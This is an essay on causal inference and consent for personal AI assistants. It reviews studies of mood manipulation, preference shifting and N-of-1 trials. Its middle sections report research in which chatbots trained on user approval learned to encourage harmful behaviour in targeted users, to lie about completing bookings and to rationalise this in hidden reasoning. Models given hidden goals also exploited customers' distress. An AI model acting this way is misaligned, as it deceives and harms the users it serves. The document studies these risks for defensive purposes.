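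The experiment assigned feeds at random, so it is good evidence that the feed affected what people wrote. It is weaker evidence about how they felt, since someone who reads fewer cheerful posts may use fewer cheerful words without being sadder. The researchers reply that imitation alone can't explain why people wrote more negative words when they saw fewer positive posts. But that increase in negative words was the smallest of the four effects, at 0.001 standard deviations.

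The dispute that followed was mostly about consent. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, Hancock's employer, had decided that its programme for protecting research participants didn't cover the experiment, because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. A month after publication, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules for research on people. But Verma was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

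Researchers still disagree about the experiment. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer as a defender of such studies and Recuber as an opponent, and says that Facebook manipulated and harmed the participants. In 2025, *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* listed the study as an example of a lack of consent.

The average harm must have been very small, but Facebook couldn't have relied on that, because it ran the experiment to measure the effect. A better defence is that Facebook's ranking software was already deciding which posts people saw, so no neutral feed existed. A personal agent that sorts messages also has to put them in some order, but it can avoid choosing that order for its effect on the user's mood.

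### Pessimistic chatbots and donations

A short conversation can change mood more clearly than a filtered feed can. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each spent three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. Some versions of the chatbot were optimistic, and others were pessimistic and dwelt on loss and death.

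People who talked to a pessimistic version of the chatbot rated their mood 1.85 points lower. They also tended to donate more, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05), and the chatbot's attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve their bad mood, and warn that malicious chatbots could exploit this.

Their own data don't fit that explanation well. Overall, participants in a *better* mood gave more, by €0.52 for each point on the scale. If that link were causal, lowering someone's mood by 1.85 points would reduce their donation by about €0.96. The pessimistic chatbots may have raised donations in some other way, perhaps by making the animals' situation seem more urgent. Or mood and giving may share a cause, such as how much someone enjoyed the conversation. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't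 test whether mood caused the higher donations. A charity that concluded from this study that sadness makes people generous could be making the same mistake as the songwriter's assistant, and would be making people feel worse for an uncertain gain.

### Recommenders that change what people want

The songwriter judges which days in the diary were good, so an assistant could produce more good days by lowering the songwriter's standards without improving the songs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar danger called "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become the user's own preferences over a long period, so the system seems to be giving users what they want.

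Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems before chatbots became common. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, which made the users easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards those tastes, more so than one that considered only the next choice.

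The table shows total engagement with the recommended items. The first row uses the tastes users had at the time. The other rows show what engagement with the same items would have been with users' initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with penalty |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
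| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best in the first row, but its recommendations were worthless when judged by users' original tastes. The last column shows the results after Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on all three scores. Engagement fell by about 30%, and the recommender chose items that users would have valued all along.

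The simulation can't show how often real recommenders change people's tastes, because Carroll and colleagues designed it to reward such changes. Random recommendations are only a rough guide to how tastes would develop without a recommender. This kind of penalty would also discourage changes that people welcome, such as learning to enjoy jazz.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbots can learn to influence people in a similar way if their developers train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some approved of answers that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to give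 in.

The model learned to do this even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified those users by details about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to tell users apart because doing so earns more approval. If 98 users in 100 reward honest advice and 2 reward encouragement, a model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets 2, and one that gives each user the response they reward gets all 100.

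Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking users out of making the booking. Adding standard safety data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

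When the researchers also asked one of the manipulative models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. So if an assistant gave a sincere-sounding explanation of why unhappiness is good for the songwriter, that would be little reassurance.

These users were simulated, so the experiments show what such training can produce but aren't evidence that it has affected real people. Still, if a songwriter who believes artists need to suffer approved whenever an assistant treated their misery as a sign of talent, training on that approval would teach the assistant to keep doing so.

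### Hidden goals and personal details

More recent studies show that models can exploit people's feelings without any special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then added a sentence to its instructions telling it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the added sentence, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

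Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money problems to do so. Under the plain instruction, the three Gemini models promoted it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies under any version of the instruction, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

Jiang and colleagues compared anxious customers with calm ones, and poor customers with comfortable ones, to check whether the models were targeting vulnerable people. The hidden goal made the nine open-source models use a customer's situation as a sales argument more often. This increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones, and 10.4 points larger for poor customers than for comfortable ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to face such arguments than those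 who knew more. *CogManip* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to use emotional control when its instructions gave it a goal such as steering users towards an option or making them more dependent.

Jiang and colleagues used scripted customers, so their study doesn't show whether the arguments would persuade real people. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated these advisers as helpful.

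Personal information can have a similar effect even when the advice stays the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI adapted its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't, and the rankings moved towards the AI's. People felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness didn't detectably change. No ranking was objectively right, so the influence wasn't necessarily harmful, but a company that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed it.

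A personal agent knows far more about its user than these systems did. If the company behind the songwriter's assistant wanted more subscriptions, the assistant could use the diary to work out which evenings the songwriter would be most likely to buy one.

### Why causal knowledge is not permission

Someone who asks an accountant to reduce their tax bill has not agreed to a pay cut, even though a pay cut would reduce it. Similarly, a songwriter who asks for help writing more good songs has not agreed to be made unhappy. Evidence that low mood improves the writing doesn't show that the songwriter would want it. The songwriter may well think 14 good writing days are not worth 100 unhappy ones. The diary doesn't record how bad a low day feels or what it does to the songwriter's family, so the assistant can't use it to judge whether the songwriter would accept that trade.

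Secrecy makes the plan worse because a songwriter who doesn't know why the assistant cancelled dinner can't object to the reason. But asking permission might weaken the effect, since sad music may affect someone less if they know why it is playing. The assistant would then have an incentive to hide what it was doing.

The sad playlist differs from the discomfort people often accept for the sake of a goal, as when runners hire coaches who put them through painful training or novelists choose editors known for harsh comments. The runner knows what the coach is doing and can leave. The playlist also works only if the songwriter feels worse, whereas the runner's pain is a by-product. A coach would have no reason to reject an equally effective painless session, and an editor's comments can improve a book even if the writer reads them cheerfully.

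Using someone's unhappiness as a means to an end isn't always wrong. An actor may agree to let a director stir up painful memories before a scene. A songwriter could ask for an hour of sad music while writing a ballad, knowing what it is for and able to turn it off. These cases are acceptable because the person has chosen the unhappiness.

That choice covers only what the person understood and agreed to. A songwriter who agrees to an hour of sad music hasn't agreed to miss dinner with friends, and one who agrees to a personal trial hasn't agreed to a lasting low mood if the trial succeeds. Someone who has been low for weeks may also lack the energy to withdraw consent, so the assistant shouldn't treat silence as agreement. The arrangement would be safer if it ended on a fixed date unless the songwriter renewed it.

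An assistant can't ask permission for everything that affects its user's mood. A deadline reminder can be stressful, but someone who asked for reminders has accepted that. The assistant needs specific permission when it chooses an action *because* of its effect on the user's mood. By this standard, it would also need permission to secretly cheer the songwriter up, although much less would be at stake.

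Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *You Are in Control of Your State* that the same person responds differently to the same event depending on their state, which includes sleep, stress and attention. A system meant to change what people do should therefore act on that state at the right moment. They call the conscious decision the least efficient of four points at which to intervene, because conscious thought handles only 40 to 60 bits per second, while the nervous system produces about 100 billion neural events per second, and because people are often wrong about why they act.

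This may be true of some habits. Better sleep might help a tired person more than advice to concentrate. But bits and neural events are different units, so the size of the gap between them means little. Biswas and colleagues also report no effect sizes, although their platform has more than 200,000 users, and many of their charts are illustrations rather than plots of measured data. Biswas and Gupta have a commercial interest in the idea. They co-founded the company that runs the platform and own shares in it, and patent applications cover the methods.

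Efficiency is also the wrong standard for deciding whether to ask, because a conscious decision is the point at which a user can refuse. People may misjudge what caused their behaviour and still know that they don't want to be miserable. Biswas and colleagues partly accept this concern. They warn that companies could use such a system to increase engagement, and say that users have a claim to know how a recommendation is meant to affect them. Songwriters who use this information to improve their own sleep are still making the decision, but they aren't if the assistant changes their state without asking.

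### Removing the incentive to use the user's mood

An assistant can ask permission only if it recognises when it needs to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent so that it gains nothing by changing the user's state. The method is for "delicate states", which are hard to define a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Mood fits this description well, because nobody can specify exactly how happy a songwriter should be.

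The method starts from a causal diagram. The assistant's action can affect the writing by two routes:

action → free time → good writing

action → mood → good writing

If the assistant's reward is good writing, the lower route gives it an incentive to control the songwriter's mood. For scoring purposes, Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrow from action to mood. They keep the arrow from mood to writing, but use the mood that would have occurred if the assistant had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. With U for the chance of good writing, a for the action, a₀ for the default and M for the resulting mood, the two scores are

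ordinary score = U(a, M(a))

path-specific score = U(a, M(a₀))

Take the songwriter whose low moods really do help, and suppose that a free evening would add 5 percentage points without affecting mood.

| Action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Do nothing | 35% | 35% |
| Play sad music every day | 42% | 35% |
| Free the evening | 40% | 40% |

An assistant trained on the ordinary score would play the sad music, while one trained on the path-specific score would free up the user's evening instead, because playing the music would not raise its score.

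The assistant can still respond to moods it didn't cause. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but uses the short path if the person happens to fall in. Similarly, the songwriter's assistant could keep the calendar clear on days when the songwriter was already low.

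The main limitation is that removing the assistant's incentive to cause harm doesn't give it a reason to avoid harm. In version B, low moods make the songwriter's work worse. The cancelled dinner described earlier lowered the songwriter's mood, but the extra time added 15 points to the chance of writing well. The path-specific score ignores the change in mood, so it rates cancelling every dinner at 35% + 15% = 50%. The songwriter would actually write well on 45% of days and be unhappy on all of them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. In their simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

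Carroll and colleagues' penalty could apply to the cancelled dinners, because it covers any departure from the expected path, whether or not the system gains from it. But it requires a reliable forecast of how the user would have changed without the system. The path-specific score requires something similar, along with a correct causal diagram and a way to observe the user's mood. If an agent takes more than one step, designers generally can't determine the score from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Williams and colleagues doubt that either approach is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

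Someone also has to decide which states are off limits. Treating mood as delicate would remove the assistant's incentive to cheer up the version B songwriter, even though doing so would improve both the songs and the songwriter's life. If the songwriter asked for help feeling better, mood would become a goal in its own right, and the designers would need a different objective.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

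The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI outright in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. Two of the bans concern manipulation:

- An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- An AI system may not exploit a vulnerability that results from someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

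Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't defend itself just by denying that it meant to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" still raises the question of what purpose an AI system can have. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to answer it, including by the designer's intentions, the product's purpose or the foreseeable harm.

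It is unclear whether the bans would cover the songwriter's assistant. Months of deliberately caused unhappiness could well count as significant harm. But secretly playing sad music changes the songwriter's mood and may not lead to any particular decision. A passing low mood also isn't among the listed vulnerabilities, although depression might count as a disability. Article 5 separately bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but this ban would probably not apply to an assistant that a songwriter uses at home.

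Neither manipulation ban mentions consent. A system could therefore change people's moods or tastes without permission and still be lawful under Article 5 if the harm wasn't significant. An experiment with effects as small as Facebook's would probably meet that condition. The airline customer's case is harder. Being very short of money might count as a specific economic situation, and the model used it to argue for the worse option. But a court would still have to decide whether losing $270 in value was significant harm, which might depend on how little money the customer had.

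## Randomised tests on a single user

Article 5 sets only an outer limit, and a songwriter can agree to many things well within it. Suppose the songwriter lets the assistant silence the phone on mornings chosen by coin toss. As in the laboratory mood experiments, neither confounding nor reverse causation could then explain a difference in the writing between those mornings and the others.

Researchers run two kinds of experiment that randomise what the same person receives at different times. In a *micro-randomised trial*, they decide at random, many times per person, whether to deliver a prompt, and usually average the results over a group. In an *N-of-1 trial*, a single person switches between conditions in random order.

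### HeartSteps and its 210 decisions per person

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive people to walk. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, tested its suggestions on 44 adults for six weeks. Each participant chose five times of day, which gave 210 decision points per person. At each one, the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion, half of them for a short walk and half for a brief movement such as stretching. A wristband then counted the person's steps for 30 minutes.

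Sending a suggestion raised the step count by 14% on average, or 35 steps compared with an average of 253, though this result was borderline (p = 0.06). The effect declined steeply, from 66% (167 steps) at the start of the study to about 16% halfway through, according to Qian, Walton and colleagues (2022) in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. The line they fitted to the data falls to zero on about day 28 and then turns negative, but they assumed a steady decline, so this is poor evidence that late prompts discouraged walking. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a six-week trial with 93 students, text messages initially added 729 steps a day, but the gain then shrank. An assistant that tested a new reminder for only a week or two could therefore overestimate its lasting value.

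Walking suggestions raised the step count by 24%, while the other suggestions had no detectable effect on it. The other suggestions may still have worked, since someone can stretch without taking a step.

The quantity that HeartSteps estimates is the *causal excursion effect*:

β(t) = E[Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0) | a prompt is appropriate at time t]

Y is the number of steps in the half hour after decision point t, 1 stands for sending a prompt, and 0 stands for not sending one. "Past" is the sequence of earlier prompts, which the app had also chosen at random. The formula compares two brief departures, or excursions, from the same schedule. Its value depends on that schedule, because someone who already gets four prompts a day may ignore a fifth. The formula leaves out times when the app never sent a prompt, such as when the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving. It measures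 the effect of sending a prompt, whether or not the person reads it. The researchers expected people to see only two of the three prompts sent on an average day.

A gain over half an hour may not last. As Qian and colleagues point out, someone who walks after a prompt may walk less later in the day. Similarly, the songwriter might write more lines by noon on silent mornings but finish no more songs by the end of the year.

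### Effects that outlast the day

An average over 44 people doesn't show whether prompts work for one particular user. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes the N-of-1 trial as the design for that question, because it averages over one person's days instead of over people. The design requires an effect that comes and goes with the treatment. *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies* gives prompts from a planning calendar as a good example, since taking them away does little harm. A songwriting course would be unsuitable, because what the user learned would carry over into the next period.

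Researchers call an effect that outlasts the treatment period *carry-over*. Suppose silencing the phone in the morning raises the chance of good writing by 10 percentage points that day and by 4 points the next, perhaps because the songwriter wakes up with a half-finished verse. Silencing it every morning would then add 14 points, but the effect a trial finds would depend on its schedule.

| Schedule | Apparent gain |
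| :--- | :--- |
| Silent every other day | 6 points |
| A coin toss each day | 10 points |
| Alternating weeks | about 13 points |
| Alternating weeks, leaving out the first day of each | 14 points |

When silent days alternate with ordinary ones, every ordinary day follows a silent one and gains 4 points, which hides part of the benefit. If a coin toss decides each day instead, silent and ordinary days are equally likely to follow a silent day, so the trial correctly measures the effect of one silent morning. But it doesn't measure the extra gain from making every morning silent. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) covers the general case, in which each result depends on the current treatment and several earlier ones, and the best schedule depends on which combination of these effects the researcher wants to estimate.

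Leaving out the first day is a *washout*, a gap that lets the previous treatment's effect wear off before measurement starts again. Some treatments need a much longer washout. The trial in *Carry-over effects in GAG therapy efficacy trial solution for bladder pain syndrome* leaves four weeks between its six-week treatment periods.

### Breathing exercises for 76 doctors

*Evaluation of two easy-to-implement digital breathing interventions* (Vetter, Kurth and Konigorski, 2026) reports N-of-1 trials with 76 junior doctors in Germany. Each doctor chose either an eight-minute mindfulness routine or "box breathing". For four weeks, they alternated between a week with the exercise and a week without it, and which came first was decided at random. They rated their stress from 1 to 10 every day in an app called StudyU, which also guided them through the trial. In the table, negative numbers mean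 less stress.

| | Mindfulness | Box breathing |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Doctors | 33 | 43 |
| Range of individual effects | −1.4 to +3.1 | −3.0 to +2.5 |
| Average effect (95% interval) | −0.18 (−0.62 to 0.26) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| "Responders" | 3 | 7 |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the exercises did little for the average doctor but may well have helped 10 individuals, or even 31. The evidence for individuals is weaker than this suggests. The 31 are all the doctors with any estimated reduction in stress, and another 25 had an estimated increase. Only two of these 56 estimates had a 95% interval that excluded zero, one in each direction. If the exercises had no effect on anyone, about three intervals would have excluded zero by chance. To be counted among the 10, a doctor needed only a 70% probability that their stress had fallen by at least half a point.

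The main problem is that each doctor supplied so little data. The trial collected 1,123 ratings, or about 15 per doctor. This is fairly typical. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (Tang and Landes, 2020) cites a review of 108 earlier N-of-1 trials in which the median was 20 measurements per person.

A trend over time can also distort the results of a short trial. Suppose a doctor's stress falls by half a point every week because a difficult hospital rotation is ending. If the exercise weeks are the first and third, average stress will be half a point higher in those weeks than in the others, and the exercise will seem harmful. If they are the second and fourth, it will seem to help by the same amount. These errors cancel out across many doctors, but each doctor still gets a wrong answer. Doing the exercise in the first and fourth weeks would remove the error if the trend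 was steady. Stress was also lower at weekends, but this did not bias the comparison because each week-long period included one.

Expectations are harder to deal with. The doctors had chosen the exercise themselves and knew when they were doing it, so they may have rated their stress lower because they expected it to fall. Drug trials avoid this with a placebo, but a songwriter will notice whether the phone is silent. The songwriter could partly fix this by rating the drafts a month later, without seeing their dates. That wouldn't help if they tried harder on silent mornings because they believed silence works. Comparing two options that sound equally promising, such as silence before and after breakfast, would reduce that problem too.

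The choice of analysis can matter as much as the design. In a 2019 trial, Daza and colleagues measured the blood glucose of two of the researchers over eight three-day periods, limiting them to four hours of sleep on some nights. Only one supplied enough data. The planned analysis found slightly higher glucose after short nights (p = 0.023), but the effect disappeared when the researchers revised their statistical model (p = 0.66). A personal agent can try dozens of statistical models in a minute, so it should record which one it will use before randomisation begins.

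### How long the songwriter would need

Suppose the songwriter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If one day's writing doesn't depend on another's, the number of days needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of good writing in the two conditions, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The squared sum is about 7.85. For a difference as large as the one in the diary,

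n = 7.85 × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.24² ≈ 62

and for the true harm in version B,

n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353

The first trial would take 124 days, and the second would take 706 days, or nearly two years. An assistant that trusted the diary would plan the shorter trial, which would have only a 22% chance of detecting the harm in version B.

The test would need fewer days if the songwriter scored each day's writing on a detailed scale. If the scores followed a bell curve and the best 40% counted as good, the harm in version B would be a shift of 0.27 standard deviations. Detecting that shift would take about 214 days per condition instead of 353, because a yes-or-no entry doesn't record the difference between a fair day and a terrible one.

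Days that resemble their neighbours can make the trial longer. In version A, good writing occurs on 60% of project days and 20% of others, so the results of any two days in the same phase have a correlation of 1/6. Suppose a coin assigns whole weeks to one condition or the other, and each week lies entirely inside or outside a project. The required number of days grows by a factor of

1 + (7 − 1) × 1/6 = 2

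Data from the seven days of a project week partly repeat one fact, that an album is under way. The four-month trial would then take about eight months and the two-year trial nearly four years.

Wang and Schork (2019), in *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials*, calculated this loss for 400 measurements of one person. With independent measurements, their example had an 85% chance of detecting the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring measurements, the chance fell to 33% if the person changed treatment once, halfway through, but only to 67% if they changed after every five measurements. Part of the fall occurs because measurements in their model also vary more as the correlation rises. Tossing a coin each day to choose the condition avoids almost all of the loss, because it splits every album between the two conditions. Short periods therefore help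 to detect an effect, but carry-over is a reason to use longer ones.

### Software that runs the trial

Much of this work is routine, and software can do it. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* lists tasks that apps could do: obtaining consent, checking eligibility, randomising, collecting data and analysing the results. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students in a psychotherapy class practised with an AI simulation. After each session, the system randomly chose whether they got AI feedback, and whether they reflected on the whole session or on individual remarks. The researchers designed this trial themselves, and the AI was part of what they were testing.

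*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes a larger role for AI, in which a model suggests what might help a particular person and an N-of-1 trial tests the suggestion when uncertainty is high. In the ACED results, agents often overlooked the experiment that mattered, which is a reason to have the assistant fill in a fixed trial plan instead of designing its own.

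*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) describes HealthGuru, a chatbot that chooses sleep advice with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and gradually favours those that seem to work. This gives the user fewer days on the worse option than a trial with equal chances would, but it can bring confounding back. Suppose the assistant silences the phone on 20% of mornings for 100 days, then raises this to 80% just as a 100-day album begins. If silence does nothing, the silent days will still show good writing 52% of the time and the other days 28%, as in the original diary. The assistant can prevent this by recording each day's probability of silence and comparing only days with the same probability.

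### What the songwriter can agree to test

Protected writing time, reminders and silent mornings are all suitable for a randomised test because the songwriter might reasonably choose either condition, can return to the old routine the next day, and loses little if the new one doesn't help. The agreement should state what the assistant will vary, what it will measure, who will see the data, and when the trial ends. The songwriter needs to know that tosses are happening, but not to have advance notice of each morning's toss.

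A trial of low mood fails these tests. In version B, the songwriter would have to spend 353 days in an imposed low mood, losing about 35 days of good writing, to learn that low mood does harm. Consent can cover some discomfort, as it did for the researchers who gave up sleep, but they designed the trial themselves and had two nights to recover after each short one. Months of low mood offer no such recovery. Making the low days rarer would help, but it would also lengthen the trial. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes set probabilities as extreme as 0.1 for ethical reasons, which makes the estimates less stable. If only one day in ten were low, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many days, or more than five years.

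The assistant can also test the same question by trying to improve the songwriter's mood. With permission, it could choose days at random to suggest a walk with a friend, then record mood and writing. If the walks made the songwriter happier and the writing no worse, the songwriter could keep taking them without worrying about losing songs. The result would apply to walks with a friend, not to good mood in general, because walks also take time that could be spent writing.

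### When to stop

The songwriter must be able to end the trial at any moment without giving a reason. The assistant should also stop it if sleep or mood falls below a level they agreed on beforehand, without waiting for statistical significance. Otherwise, the trial should run until its planned end date.

Stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false alarm more likely. If the silent phone has no effect, a single check at the end has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks raise this to about 19%, and a personal agent could check every day. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) addresses this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. The songwriter can then look at the results daily and stop whenever they seem clear. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one, and the guarantee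 is only approximate early in the trial.

The assistant should classify each morning by its coin toss, even if the songwriter doesn't stick to the result. Suppose silence has no effect, and the writing goes well on 40 of 100 mornings assigned to silence and 40 of 100 ordinary ones. On 20 of the bad silent mornings, the songwriter gives up and turns the phone back on. If the assistant counts those as ordinary mornings, silence will seem to help, with good writing on 40 of 80 silent mornings (50%) and 40 of 120 ordinary ones (33%). Counting by coin toss gives the correct 40% for both.

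### Borrowing evidence from other users

One songwriter would need about two years to answer a single question about a phone. Fifty songwriters could supply the same 706 days of data in about two weeks, but their combined result would be an average for the group.

A compromise called *partial pooling* combines each person's result with the group's:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

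w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the person's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across people. Suppose the songwriter's 60-day trial shows a gain of 15 points from silent mornings, with a standard error of about 12.6 points. Other users gain 2 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then w is about 0.14, and the combined estimate is a gain of just under 4 points. The songwriter's own result gets little weight because it is so noisy, and it would get even less if everyone responded in nearly the same way.

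The method assumes that, before the trial, nothing distinguishes this songwriter from the other users, and that people's true effects cluster around a single average. If silence adds 10 points for half of all songwriters and subtracts 10 for the rest, the average effect is zero, and pooling will pull each person's estimate towards zero even though nobody's true effect is zero. Daza repeats a similar warning from the writer Todd Rose that an average can hide what matters most about an individual.

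The group may also be unusual. Vetter and colleagues invited more than 8,000 doctors and ended up with 76. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyses data from ten people in HeartSteps II, a year-long successor to the first trial, and includes only people who were missing less than 40% of their key data. People who keep answering an app's questions for a year may respond to prompts differently from people who give up. Pooling also requires users to share their records, whereas the data from a songwriter's own trial can stay on their phone.

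## Deciding when no test is possible or allowed

A songwriter may not want to let coin tosses decide their mornings or to wait two years for a result. The assistant then has only the diary from version A, in which the writing went well on 52 of 100 low days and 28 of 100 other days. Suppose it is considering cancelling Thursday's dinner with friends without telling the songwriter, on the theory that a disappointing evening will lead to a good song. Before deciding, it can make several checks that don't require an experiment, most of which take only a few minutes.

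### Naming the action

The assistant should start by writing down what it would actually do, which is cancel a dinner. *Target trial emulation*, a method from epidemiology, makes this step more exact. As *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* explains, researchers first write the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer their question, then imitate that trial as closely as they can with existing data. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* lists the parts of such a protocol. For the dinner, they might look like this:

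| Part of the protocol | The trial | The diary |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Eligible days | Days with a dinner planned | No record of plans |
| Options compared | Cancel the dinner or keep it | No cancelled dinners |
| Assignment | Coin toss | Whatever happened to the songwriter |
| Follow-up | From the cancellation to the next evening | One entry each evening |
| Outcome | Good writing the next day | Good writing each day |

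The diary and this trial have only the outcome in common, so the diary can't show what cancelling a dinner does. It would be a poor substitute even for a trial of mood, because the songwriter records mood in the evening, after the writing. Asking about mood each morning would be an easy fix.

Writing a protocol guards against design mistakes. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one bias that the investigators could have introduced themselves. But a protocol doesn't remove confounding. The meta-analysis *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* concludes that emulations are most useful when they can closely match the trial.

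### Asking about the album

The assistant should next list rival explanations for the pattern, which language models do fairly well. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models summaries of four published health studies, and all four models suggested plausible confounders that the studies hadn't measured. But a list can't show which explanation is true, and it may leave out the right one.

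The songwriter can often settle the matter in a sentence, though no amount of extra diary data could. The assistant might ask, "Were you in the middle of anything big this spring?" and learn about the album. It can then compare low days with other days, separately for days inside and outside the project. As in the first section's table, the writing rate is 60% on project days and 20% on the rest, whatever the mood, so the link between mood and writing disappears.

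Asking also helps the assistant choose a better action. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) compares predicting a bad outcome with finding out what would prevent it. In its education example, midterm grades may predict which students will drop out, but a calculus test is a better guide to who needs tutoring. Suppose students stay only if they have enough time and know enough calculus, and that a quarter lack time and, independently, a quarter lack calculus. The college can fix one problem per student, and each fix costs a tenth of what keeping a student is worth. By the paper's formulas, knowing exactly which students will leave is worth 14 retained students per 100, after costs, while knowing only who lacks calculus is worth 27.5. Mood is like the midterm grade, and the album is like the calculus test, because the assistant can protect time for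 an album.

The answer depends on how accurately the songwriter remembers. If the songwriter miscategorized one day in five at random, low days would still look better by about 18 points within each category, even if mood had no effect. A gap that remains within the categories is therefore weak evidence that mood matters. Dated drafts and studio bookings would be more reliable than memory.

A songwriter may also believe that artists must suffer, and so might remember the album as a miserable time or judge a song more kindly because it came out of a bad day. The second effect biases the diary itself, and questions about projects can't correct it. To limit the first, the assistant should ask about the album before mentioning the pattern, and ask for dates instead of opinions. If the songwriter replies that the sad days are obviously the good ones, the assistant learns what the songwriter believes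 but gains little evidence about what causes the good songs.

### A negative control

A *negative control* is a comparison that should show no link unless the analysis is biased. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that a control outcome must be one the supposed cause can't affect, and must be open to the same bias as the real outcome. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* suggests using outcomes that occurred before the supposed cause. For the songwriter, that could be the number of songs finished last month, since today's mood can't change it.

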